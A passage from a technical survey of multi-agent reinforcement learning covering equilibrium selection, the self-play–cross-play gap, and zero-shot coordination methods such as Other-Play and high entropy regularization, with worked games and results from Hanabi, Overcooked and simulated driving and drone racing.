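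OptiMAPPO earned 11 per round in the Climb Game and 10 in every version of the penalty game. Two general exploration methods, one of which added noise to MAPPO's advantages, earned 7 in the Climb Game and 2 in the penalty games with negative $k$. Zhao and colleagues report that OptiMAPPO outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and Overcooked kitchens, and matched them on the other six. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it ignored much of the data. Clipping also improved MAA2C on the one robot task where they tried it.

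The theory shows only that the clipped update leaves an optimal policy unchanged. It may leave other equilibria unchanged too, so this doesn't prove that the agents will find the best one. Optimistic agents also blame bad outcomes on their partners, so in the noisy Climb Game, a reward of 14 for B would look better to them than the reliable 11 for A. When rewards are random, Zhao and colleagues suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, but leave testing this to future work.

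### Reaching the best equilibrium through small mistakes

Occasional mistakes can let agents escape a poor equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an actor-critic method with a guarantee about which equilibrium the agents favor in the long run. The critic estimates the value of every joint action in each state, and the actor treats these values as the payoffs of a one-step game.

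Log-linear learning is an update rule in which, each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. That agent picks each action with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{-r}$, where $r$ is the reward the action would earn and $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate of mistakes. In a common-reward game, the share of time the agents spend at each joint action is also proportional to $\varepsilon^{-r}$. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, agents in the Climb Game would pick A together about 90% of the time.

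As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, but agents that start at B take longer to leave. On the easiest route, agent 2 switches to C (reward 6), then agent 1 switches to A (reward 0), and finally agent 2 switches to A. The expected wait is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ rounds, or about ten million at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov potential games with many states, where log-linear learning favors the policies with the highest potential. Ordinary A2C has no such guarantee, because it updates all the agents at once and its random actions become rarer as its policies become more deterministic.

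## Training alone or in separate teams, then acting together

A team that reaches the best equilibrium has learned to work with its own members. Those members may still fail with anyone else, because each agent's policy fits the partners it trained with. There are three ways to train agents and then bring them together:

1. Train each agent with no other agent present, then put several of them in one environment.
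2. Train the agents together and keep the team intact. Its return is then the self-play return. Despite the name, the agents need not be copies of each other.
3. Train several teams separately, then mix agents from different teams. The return of a mixed team is the cross-play return.

### Measuring self-play and cross-play

Suppose a designer trains a pair of agents $S$ times, changing only the random seed. Run $i$ produces a policy $\pi_i^1$ for the first agent and $\pi_i^2$ for the second. Let $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ be the expected return when the first agent comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play return of two runs as the average over the two ways of exchanging partners:

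$$\mathrm{XP}(i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) + J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\big].$$

The cross-play matrix has $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Its diagonal holds the self-play returns and the other entries hold the returns of mixed pairs. The two averages are

$$\overline{\mathrm{SP}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{\mathrm{XP}} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2),$$

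and the difference $\overline{\mathrm{SP}} - \overline{\mathrm{XP}}$ is the self-play–cross-play gap.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced this test as a cheap substitute for trials with people. If agents from two runs of the same program can't work together, they are unlikely to work with agents from a different program, let alone with humans. A high cross-play return doesn't show that they will succeed with those partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for working with unseen partners.

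For teams of $n$ agents, Chirra and colleagues take each member from a different run and average over all ways of assigning runs to positions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) instead recommends adding the agent under test to a team of copies of a single unfamiliar agent. If the team fails, the cause is then a mismatch between the tested agent and its teammates, not one among the teammates themselves.

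### The two doors under each arrangement

An agent training alone at the wall with two equally distant doors gets through whichever door it picks, so both doors earn 1, both advantages are zero, and the exact gradient is zero. Sampled updates can still move the policy while the critic is inaccurate. For example, if the critic starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.04 and the agent has one logit for going left, then from even odds a trip through the left door raises the logit by 0.02 and a trip through the right door lowers it by 0.02. The policy changes randomly until the critic's estimate reaches 1, and then the updates vanish. The agent's final preference depends on its initial weights and these early samples.

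Two agents that train this way go left with some probabilities $p$ and $q$, and they collide with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The runs are independent, and $p$ and $q$ each average 1/2 over many runs, so the average collision rate is 1/2, though a particular pair may collide every time or never.

Now suppose the left door is nearer to both agents, so that it is worth 1 and the right door 0.9. The solo gradient on the logit becomes $0.1\,p(1-p)$, which always favors left. Both agents learn to go left, so they collide every time they act together. If they split up, one would earn 1 and the other 0.9. Collisions become more likely as each agent gets better at its own problem.

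Agents that train together learn to take different doors, whether or not one door is nearer. Initial weights and sampling noise settle which agent goes left, so about half of all runs send agent 1 left and the other half send it right. Here is the cross-play matrix for four runs with equal doors, where agent 1 goes left in runs 1, 2 and 4 and right in run 3:

| | Agent 2 from run 1 | Agent 2 from run 2 | Agent 2 from run 3 | Agent 2 from run 4 |
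|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 from run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 from run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 from run 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play return is 1 and the cross-play return is 1/2, since 6 of the 12 mixed pairs collide. Across both versions of the problem, the average collision rates after training are:

| Agents | Equal doors | Left door nearer to both |
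|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| From the same run | 0 | 0 |
| From different runs | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A nearer door doesn't help agents from different runs. It makes one role more attractive, but nothing determines which agent should have it.

The loss grows with the number of options. In a matching game with $k$ equally good options, every run learns to match perfectly and earns 1. Each run settles on any given option with probability $1/k$, so two runs agree with probability

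$$k \cdot \frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten options, agents that always succeed with their own partners succeed with only a tenth of the others on average. Cross-play improves if runs settle on some options more often than others. For example, if half of all runs settle on one option and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the cross-play success rate rises from 0.10 to about 0.28.

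Untrained agents that choose at random also earn $1/k$. The expected cross-play return stays at $1/k$ throughout training, because the policies of different runs are independent and, averaged over runs, choose each option with equal probability. Meanwhile, the self-play return rises from $1/k$ to 1.

Larger teams can do even worse. In the four-agent permutation game, where all agents must choose different actions, a team drawn from four separate runs succeeds 9% of the time on average, no more often than random play. If only one member of a trained team is replaced by an agent from another run, the team succeeds 25% of the time, because the newcomer has to choose the one action the other three don't take.

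### Why the convergence theorems don't help

The single-agent theorems show at most that each solo policy is optimal in the environment where it trained. They don't limit how badly two such policies can perform together. Giving the network inputs for other agents doesn't help if those inputs stay at zero throughout solo training, because the weights attached to them receive no gradient. The agent's first reaction to a partner then depends on the initial values of those weights.

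The theorems for potential games describe the joint policy that emerges from one run. A mixed team combines parts of several joint policies, and no learning process has produced that combination. For a common-reward game in which every run has reached an equilibrium, the definition of equilibrium does imply something about cross-play:

$$J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) \le \min\big\{J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2),\; J(\pi_j^1, \pi_j^2)\big\}.$$

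The mixed pair differs from run $i$'s team only in its second agent and from run $j$'s team only in its first. Changing one agent cannot raise the return of an equilibrium, so if both runs converged to equilibria, the mixed pair earns no more than either original team. Convergence gives no lower bound on what the pair earns. In the two-door problem, the upper bound is 1 for every mixed pair, but half of them earn 0.

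A guarantee for mixed teams requires a further condition. It is enough that all runs reach the same equilibrium, or that the agents' strategies in different equilibria are interchangeable. Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go are interchangeable, so any one of them gives an agent a worst-case guarantee, as Bard and colleagues point out. Equilibria in cooperative games are generally not interchangeable.

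### Experiments with solo-trained agents

In the clearest experiment on solo training, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used PPO to train drone-racing policies to fly three laps of a 75-meter course with seven gates. The policies trained alone had the fastest average lap time of any method tested, 4.93 seconds. But when four copies of one such policy raced each other in simulation, they had an 85% probability of colliding at the first gate.

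This is the problem of the nearer door. Every copy has learned the course's fastest line, and they all try to fly it at the same moment. The policies also had no information about their opponents, so they couldn't have swerved to avoid them even if they had learned how. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing the same line from the effect of not seeing opponents. Racing is also competitive, and in a larger set of 64,000 simulated races against mixed opponents, the solo-trained policies won more often than any others, although they crashed out of most of their races.

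Geles and colleagues also trained four drones together with independent PPO, giving each its own network and a view of the others. The drones avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on complementary racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing.

Pairing an agent with copies of itself gives different results from cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. If an agent always makes the same choice, its copies always fail at the two doors and always succeed in the matching game, while agents from different runs succeed half the time in both. Testing with copies therefore exaggerates incompatibility when agents must take different roles and hides it when they must do the same thing.

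An earlier study of driving and robot navigation, *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals* (Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura, 2019), found that solo-trained agents were a useful starting point for joint training. The researchers first trained each agent alone with an actor-critic method. The agents had to cross paths to reach their goals, and in the examples shown they would have collided if they had all followed their solo policies. The researchers then froze these policies and trained a second network for each agent to adjust its behavior around the others. They compared the result with agents that trained together from scratch and received one another's actions during training. The table gives average success rates over five seeds.

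| Task | Together from scratch | Alone first, then together |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, fixed goal lanes | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Two cars, varying goal lanes | 0% | 94.3% |
| Two robots | 36.9% | 91.0% |
| Three robots | 0% | 88.0% |

Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues attribute the failures of training from scratch to the order in which agents learn. One agent improves first, the other adapts to its still clumsy behavior, and each then keeps the other stuck in a poor local optimum. When agents can already reach their goals before they train together, each has less of this clumsy behavior to adapt to. These results support solo training as a first stage, but the agents still needed joint training to avoid collisions.

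The same kind of clash can occur without reinforcement learning. *Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) combined robot policies that had each learned from demonstrations by a single robot. In one comparison, the researchers steered each of two robots without regard to the other in a task with a cube. The robots often finished the task given enough time, but in other trials both reached for the cube at once, which caused delays, collisions and sometimes complete failure. The full method avoided this partly by sending only the closer robot to the cube.

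### How much agents lose with partners from another run

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues measured the loss in small grid worlds that agents see from a first-person view. They called their measure joint policy correlation. It divides the self-play–cross-play gap by the self-play return:

$$R_- = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{SP}} - \overline{\mathrm{XP}}}{\overline{\mathrm{SP}}}.$$

In their laser-tag game, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest of three maps, two agents from the same run scored a total of 30.44 points, while two from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest, the total fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The loss was 0.3% in a game of gathering apples and 2.2% in a task where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these two tasks don't require coordination, so an agent's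 policy can be good whatever its partner does.

They trained the agents with Reactor, an actor-critic method that, unlike A2C, reuses old experience. They saw similar effects with a form of Q-learning, so the problem isn't limited to one algorithm. However, laser tag is partly competitive, so a lower combined score doesn't necessarily mean that a shared convention has broken down.

Hanabi gives stronger evidence about conventions because it is fully cooperative. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they try to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can share information only through hints, each of which identifies all of one player's cards of a single color or number. There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players also infer information from a teammate's choice of hint.

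Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a large-scale actor-critic method from the same family as A3C. They took the agents from the ten best of 50 independent two-player runs and had each one play 1,000 games with every other. Each agent scored 20 or more in self-play. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored close to zero with every other agent. Scores fell similarly in four-player teams that combined agents from two runs.

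The agents had learned different codes. One used color hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard. Another used different colors to tell its partner which card to play. An agent that mistakes a discard signal for a play signal is likely to play a card that doesn't fit. Three such mistakes end the game, and Bard and colleagues scored games that ended this way as zero. Much of the earlier work on Hanabi gave credit for the cards played before the third mistake, which would have made the drop look smaller. Later training methods largely closed the gap in Hanabi, but ordinary independent learning still produces large gaps in other games. In Yokai, a newer cooperative card game, Chirra and colleagues report that IPPO had a return of 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play.

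Cross-play results need many runs to be reliable, because the returns of mixed pairs often fall into separate clusters instead of varying around one average. In the two-door problem, three runs all adopt the same convention a quarter of the time, and a researcher would then measure no gap. With five runs the chance is 1 in 16, and with ten it is about 1 in 500.

The entries of a cross-play matrix are not independent, because each run appears in several of them. Eight runs give 56 entries that pair different runs, and three weak runs would affect 36 of these. Wolski and colleagues found a case with three weak runs out of eight. To estimate the uncertainty of an average, they use each run in only one pairing with another run from the same implementation.

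Wolski and colleagues also asked whether changing only the seed makes the test too easy, since agents from different developers would differ in many more ways. They trained agents for Yokai with 11 versions of one program, which differed in details such as network type, discount factor and learning-rate schedule. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between runs of the same version and 4.85 between different versions, so these details made no measurable difference. The result covers one game and a training method designed for compatibility with new partners, and it may not carry over to plain IPPO.

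### Studies that found little or no gap

Some independently trained agents work together without difficulty. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a method called NOMAD. It starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, then trains that policy on a map of a second city using IPPO. All the cars share one network, and a penalty discourages them from departing from the imitation policy. For each of three pairs of cities, Wang and colleagues trained five runs and tested all 25 pairings at many points in training. Success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. When success peaked for the transfer from Boston to Singapore, both rates were 94.3%.

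Wang and colleagues attribute the successful coordination to the common imitation policy and the penalty that keeps each run close to it. Their explanation fits the theory of basins of attraction. If every run of the splitting game starts well inside the same basin, they all reach the same split and cross-play is perfect, even though the game has two incompatible equilibria.

A simpler explanation is that the cars seldom had to coordinate. The median test scene in Singapore had three vehicles, and a vehicle was typically 27 meters from its nearest neighbor. Before any practice on the Singapore map, the imitation policy failed in 57.7% of episodes, but only 3.9% of episodes involved both a failure and a collision. Most failures came from leaving the road or running out of time. A cross-play test in dense traffic, or one with runs that started from random weights, would help separate the two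 explanations.

Agents that coordinated well with partners from other training runs succeeded less often when the other vehicles replayed recorded human trajectories and could not react. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on the other car's cooperation. Real drivers can make room, so this test is harsher than driving among people, but it illustrates why good cross-play is not enough for human traffic.

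Different training histories can cause coordination failures that a shared history can prevent. In a case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers trained two language models, each on a different country's driving conventions, and then had them share a road. The models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. The researchers chose the conflicting conventions deliberately, whereas in independent reinforcement learning such conflicts arise by chance.

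A learning method can lead separate runs to similar behavior even without common demonstrations. Bard and colleagues also trained Hanabi agents with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, and every run produced nearly the same strategy. Most of the agents' hints were about numbers, and these typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the similarity is that the agents remembered only the last action, which leaves room for fewer conventions. Another is that the agents lost every game at first, which pushed all their value estimates towards zero and gave the runs almost the same starting point. The best two-player Rainbow agent scored 20.6 in self-play, about two points below the best actor-critic agent, though it trained on far less experience.

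LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, make a more general claim for independent learning. They trained IPPO agents on a task in which two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. The average reward was 125 with the original team and 129 when an agent trained with a form of Q-learning replaced one member in each episode. LeRoy and Kolb argue that an IPPO agent doesn't learn to rely on any one partner's habits because its partners constantly change during training.

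This is weak evidence because the standard deviations, 142 and 154, were larger than the averages. With 100 episodes per condition, for instance, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 41 points, so a loss of a quarter of the reward could go undetected. Most of the original team also stayed, and the agents' equipment already determined who should observe and who should chase. The proposed explanation can't hold in general, because the Yokai agents and the racing drones also learned alongside changing partners.

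### Which tasks produce a gap

A large gap can have causes other than conflicting conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, distinguish three causes: some training runs produce poor policies, some policies fail in unfamiliar situations, and some policies follow incompatible conventions. Only the last is a coordination problem in the strict sense.

They illustrate the second cause with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light. Bob sees the number and guesses the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could guess correctly with any partner. But ten pairs of Q-learning agents that succeeded in self-play failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned only about the lights that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an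 Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They trained ten PPO runs in each of five kitchens. They also trained ten runs in which each episode began from a situation recorded while agents from different runs played together. The agents in these runs still learned only with their own partners but met a much wider range of situations.

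| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Varied starting situations removed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in these kitchens. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because all ten runs drew on the same recorded situations, which could also have led the agents to learn similar habits.

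The number of good solutions helps predict whether there will be a gap. Gessler and colleagues attribute the negligible gaps in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages to the small number of ways to earn a high return, which leads separate runs to similar behavior. When there are many good solutions, the gap also depends on whether they are compatible. For example, agents that gather apples may learn different routes in different runs and still do as well together, because the best route for one hardly depends on the other's.

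If the solutions are incompatible, the gap depends on whether the agents can observe something that singles out one solution. Two agents that each stand nearer to a different door have such a cue, even if they trained alone, but agents equally far from both doors do not. Fixed differences in ability, like those between observers and drones, can also assign roles. A cue works only if it leads the agents to compatible actions, and when the same door is nearer to everyone, it leads them to incompatible ones.

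Hidden information tends to widen the gap, because agents must interpret one another's behavior, and those from separate runs can learn different meanings for the same action. In laser tag, the loss grew as the maps became larger and the agents saw less of them. The original Overcooked kitchens hide nothing from the cooks, so Gessler and colleagues built new ones in which the cooks see only their surroundings and may not know which recipe to prepare. In the six layouts that Chirra and colleagues report, self-play agents earned returns of 145 to 195 with their own partners but −81 to 40 in cross-play. Varying the starting situations no longer solved the problem, leaving gaps of 58 to 216.

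In some of these layouts no fixed rule is enough, so the cooks have to work out conventions as they play. An agent could succeed by watching its partner, noticing a mismatch and changing its own behavior. Ordinary self-play provides little incentive to learn this, because the agent's training partner already shares its conventions.

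## Training methods that make separately trained agents compatible

Designers who can't train their agents together can still agree on a training method. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a method whose agents, trained in separate runs, work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, poses the problem using the example of car makers whose vehicles must deal with each other in new traffic situations every day. The designers all know the rules of the game and agree on a learning algorithm, but they don't share random seeds, policies or conventions. They also have no common labels for the actions, so they can't agree that every agent will take the option called A.

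### The lever game and Other-Play

In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. If every lever pays 1 and the players have no shared labels, they match a tenth of the time. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead. Agents that train together never settle on it, because they can earn 1 by agreeing on any of the others. When paired with a partner from another training run, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two agents that both look for a lever they can identify without labels will choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with that payoff, and each will earn 0.9.

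Other-Play is a training objective that rewards this choice. It uses the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabeling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Each agent trains with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabeling $\phi$, so the objective is

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

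If both agents always pull the same full-paying lever, their self-play return is 1. But the relabeling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine levers equally often, so $J_{\text{OP}}$ is only 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so always pulling it gives a $J_{\text{OP}}$ of 0.9.

Relabeling both agents in the same way never changes their return. Hu and colleagues used this to show that Other-Play's objective is also the expected return when each agent gets its own independent relabeling. This makes Other-Play easy to add to an existing program, which only has to give each agent its own independently relabeled version of the environment at the start of every training episode. The learning algorithm, whether A2C or IPPO, stays the same. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colors. An agent can't learn that a red hint means "play" if its partner may see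 the same card as blue.

Other-Play doesn't help when every good option is interchangeable with another. In the two-option matching game, its best possible return is 1/2. It also changes only which policy is best, and the agents still have to find that policy. Against a partner that pulls all ten levers equally often, the 0.9 lever earns 0.09 on average and each of the others earns 0.10, so an exact policy gradient at first moves away from the 0.9 lever. It moves towards that lever only if the partner already chooses it more than about 11% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, which used joint-action learning with exact gradients, the agents did settle on the 0.9 lever and kept earning 0.9 with new partners.

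### When Other-Play has more than one best answer

Hu and colleagues argued that no learning method can do better than Other-Play if the parties share no labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that this argument assumes a single best policy, and that some games have several best policies that are incompatible with each other.

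Their example has two levers and two rounds. The agents earn 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both agents choose at random. If they happen to match, they now have a shared history to build on, and there are two ways to use it. Both can repeat the lever that worked, or both can switch to the other one. If they failed to match, they randomize again. Either strategy has an expected return of

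$$\underbrace{0}_{\text{round 1}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0}_{\text{round 2}} = \tfrac12,$$

which is the best that Other-Play allows. But when an agent that repeats meets one that switches, every success in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected return is −1/2. If runs learn the two strategies equally often, the average cross-play return is 0.

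Adding a third lever removes the ambiguity. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) point out that agents who match in the first round can then be sure of matching again only if they both repeat their choice, because switching would leave them two levers to choose from. Agents who fail to match can both move to the one lever that neither has used. They match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second, so they average 4/3 matches over the two rounds.

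Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaking rule for games that do have several answers. Each party trains a set of policies with Other-Play, up to 32 in the experiments, and keeps the one with the highest score. The scoring function is a neural network with random weights, and all parties use the same random seed for it. Before scoring a game, the program removes the labels by rewriting the record to show only which actions repeat earlier ones. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a version of Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem. In two small test games, the method's cross-play returns came close to the theoretical maximum.

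They were nevertheless dissatisfied with their own solution, because a randomly chosen scoring function is an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. A preference for simpler strategies would be easier to defend, and in the two-lever game it would favor repeating. It wouldn't help in their other test game, where one agent has an extra task in a third round. Other-Play uses this difference between the agents to determine which one switches levers after a failed first round, but the choice is still arbitrary. Randomizing again would be more sensible with a stranger, but it earns less under the formal objective, so no method that is optimal for that objective will learn it.

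Treutlein and colleagues therefore suggested a stricter problem, in which the parties agree only on the general idea of an algorithm and share no code, parameters or seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested how much such details matter to Other-Play. The 11 versions of one program described in the previous section all used Other-Play on top of IPPO, and agents from different versions worked together as well as agents from the same version. The 95% confidence intervals for the average score were 4.61 to 5.17 within a version and 4.75 to 4.94 across versions. The researchers had trained 22 versions and dropped the 11 that scored below 5 in self-play, so the result applies to implementations that already play competently. They also chose how the versions differed and built them all from a single code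 base. Implementations by separate teams working from a written description might differ more.

### Learning the symmetries, or doing without them

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which may not be available for a large environment. Muglich and colleagues learn substitutes for these symmetries. They first train several ordinary teams and freeze their policies. They then train a transformation of the observations, paired with a fixed swap of actions, so that the frozen policies still earn high returns when it is applied. A successful transformation turns one good convention into another, even if it isn't an exact symmetry of the rules. Other-Play then uses the learned transformations in place of known symmetries.

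In two-player Hanabi, plain IPPO had an average cross-play score of 4.02. Other-Play raised it to 8.61 with all 120 color symmetries and to 21.64 with 11 learned transformations, while self-play scores stayed between 23.7 and 24.1. Color symmetry therefore accounts for only part of the incompatibility between Hanabi agents. In an Overcooked kitchen with hidden recipes, the learned transformations raised cross-play from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mostly because agents did worse with their own partners. The method also still has the problem seen in the two-lever game, because no relabeling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

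As Chirra and colleagues describe off-belief learning, a method from 2021, agents interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had produced them, so they can't develop private codes that build on one another. If the reference policy acts at random, a hint conveys only its meaning under the rules. Training proceeds in levels, each using the level below as its reference, and requires a simulator that can replay hypothetical histories. The original version scored 23.76 in cross-play in two-player Hanabi. According to Muglich and colleagues, it fails in the repeated three-lever game, where an agent that assumes its partner acts at random has no reason to prefer any lever.

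Other researchers train agents with a varied set of partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, note that this variety often isn't enough for reliable play with unfamiliar partners, and they also block some of the environment's states during training. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) extends Other-Play by letting each agent use what its partner is attending to as a cue during play.

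### A strong entropy bonus

The entropy coefficient, a setting that independent policy-gradient agents already have, affects their compatibility. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that a large enough coefficient leads every run to the same symmetry-equivariant policy, meaning one that no relabeling of the game changes. The result applies to Dec-POMDPs, which are common-reward games where each agent sees only part of the state.

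They illustrate the idea with a one-step game, in which both agents receive the reward shown:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn either A or B and get a return of 2. An agent from an A run and one from a B run get −2 when paired, so the average cross-play return over many runs is 0. C is the safe option because it gives a return of 1 whatever the partner does.

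With entropy coefficient $\beta$, a policy stops changing when each action's logit equals its expected return divided by $\beta$, up to a constant. At $\beta = 1.2$, this happens in the game above when each agent picks C 44% of the time and A and B 28% each. If both agents slightly favour A over B, that preference grows when four times the probability of A exceeds $\beta$ and otherwise dies out. At $\beta = 1.2$, four times the probability of A is about 1.11, so the preference dies out. At $\beta = 1.0$, it is 1.08, so the preference grows and runs again split into an A group and a B group. The change occurs at about $\beta = 1.10$, and in Forkel and colleagues' experiments it fell between 1.0 and 1.2.

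The agents at $\beta = 1.2$ are compatible but earn only 0.69 on average, because they still choose A and B more than half the time. If they instead take their most probable action after training, a step called greedification (Forkel et al.), both always pick C and earn 1. This works because the logits rank the actions by expected return, so even a very random policy can give the best action the highest probability. The ranking is based on a partner that plays as randomly as it did in training.

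### What the entropy theorem proves

The theorem applies to policies with a separate logit for every action after every possible history of observations. For each game there is a finite threshold, and for any coefficient above it:

- only one joint policy has an entropy-regularized gradient of zero,
- no symmetry of the game changes that policy, and
- agents that follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps reach it from any starting point.

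All runs therefore end with the same policy, and cross-play returns equal self-play returns.

The proof starts from an infinitely large coefficient, where only the entropy bonus counts and every agent ends up choosing uniformly at random. Lowering the coefficient a little shifts this resting point slightly without creating a new one. Forkel and colleagues also show that a strong bonus keeps all the logits small, so every path eventually enters the region around the resting point, where the distance to it can only shrink. The resting point must be symmetric because relabeling the game would turn it into a resting point, and there is only one.

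An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for noisy gradient estimates and steps of ordinary size, which is closer to what A2C does. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still believe it is true. The paper now claims only that if finite steps converge, they converge to the symmetric policy.

The result also depends on how the bonus enters the update. In A2C and PPO, the bonus raises the entropy of the policy in the situations the agent encounters, but an action gets no credit for leading to situations where the agent can be more random later. The maximum-entropy objective, a common alternative, does give this credit. Forkel and colleagues show how this can cause problems by adding a second round to their game. The round takes place only after a reward of 2, and in it each agent chooses among ten actions that all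 give zero reward. Choosing uniformly among them has an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so under the maximum-entropy objective a match on A or B is worth up to $2 + 4.6\beta$ to the two agents together. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the incompatible conventions more attractive.

The theorem does not guarantee that the common policy is good. In the matching game, that policy mixes the actions evenly and earns a return of 1/2 in both self-play and cross-play.

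### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with memory in Hanabi and changed little besides the entropy coefficient. These are their average scores out of 25, with each agent always taking its most probable action:

| Players | Low coefficient: self-play | Low coefficient: cross-play | High coefficient: self-play | High coefficient: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
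| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. At 0.01, four-player teams made up of agents from different runs lost nearly every game. At 0.05, these mixed teams scored almost as well as the original teams, though self-play scores were a quarter of a point lower than at 0.01. With two players, agents from different runs scored 24.45, beating the previous record of 24.30, which was set by a more elaborate method derived from off-belief learning.

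Each average comes from only four runs, or five in the five-player game, and the cross-play scores at the low coefficient are unstable. In an appendix, two-player agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 and apparently the same other settings scored 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The high-coefficient result seems more reliable, since the appendix score for 0.05 is 24.48.

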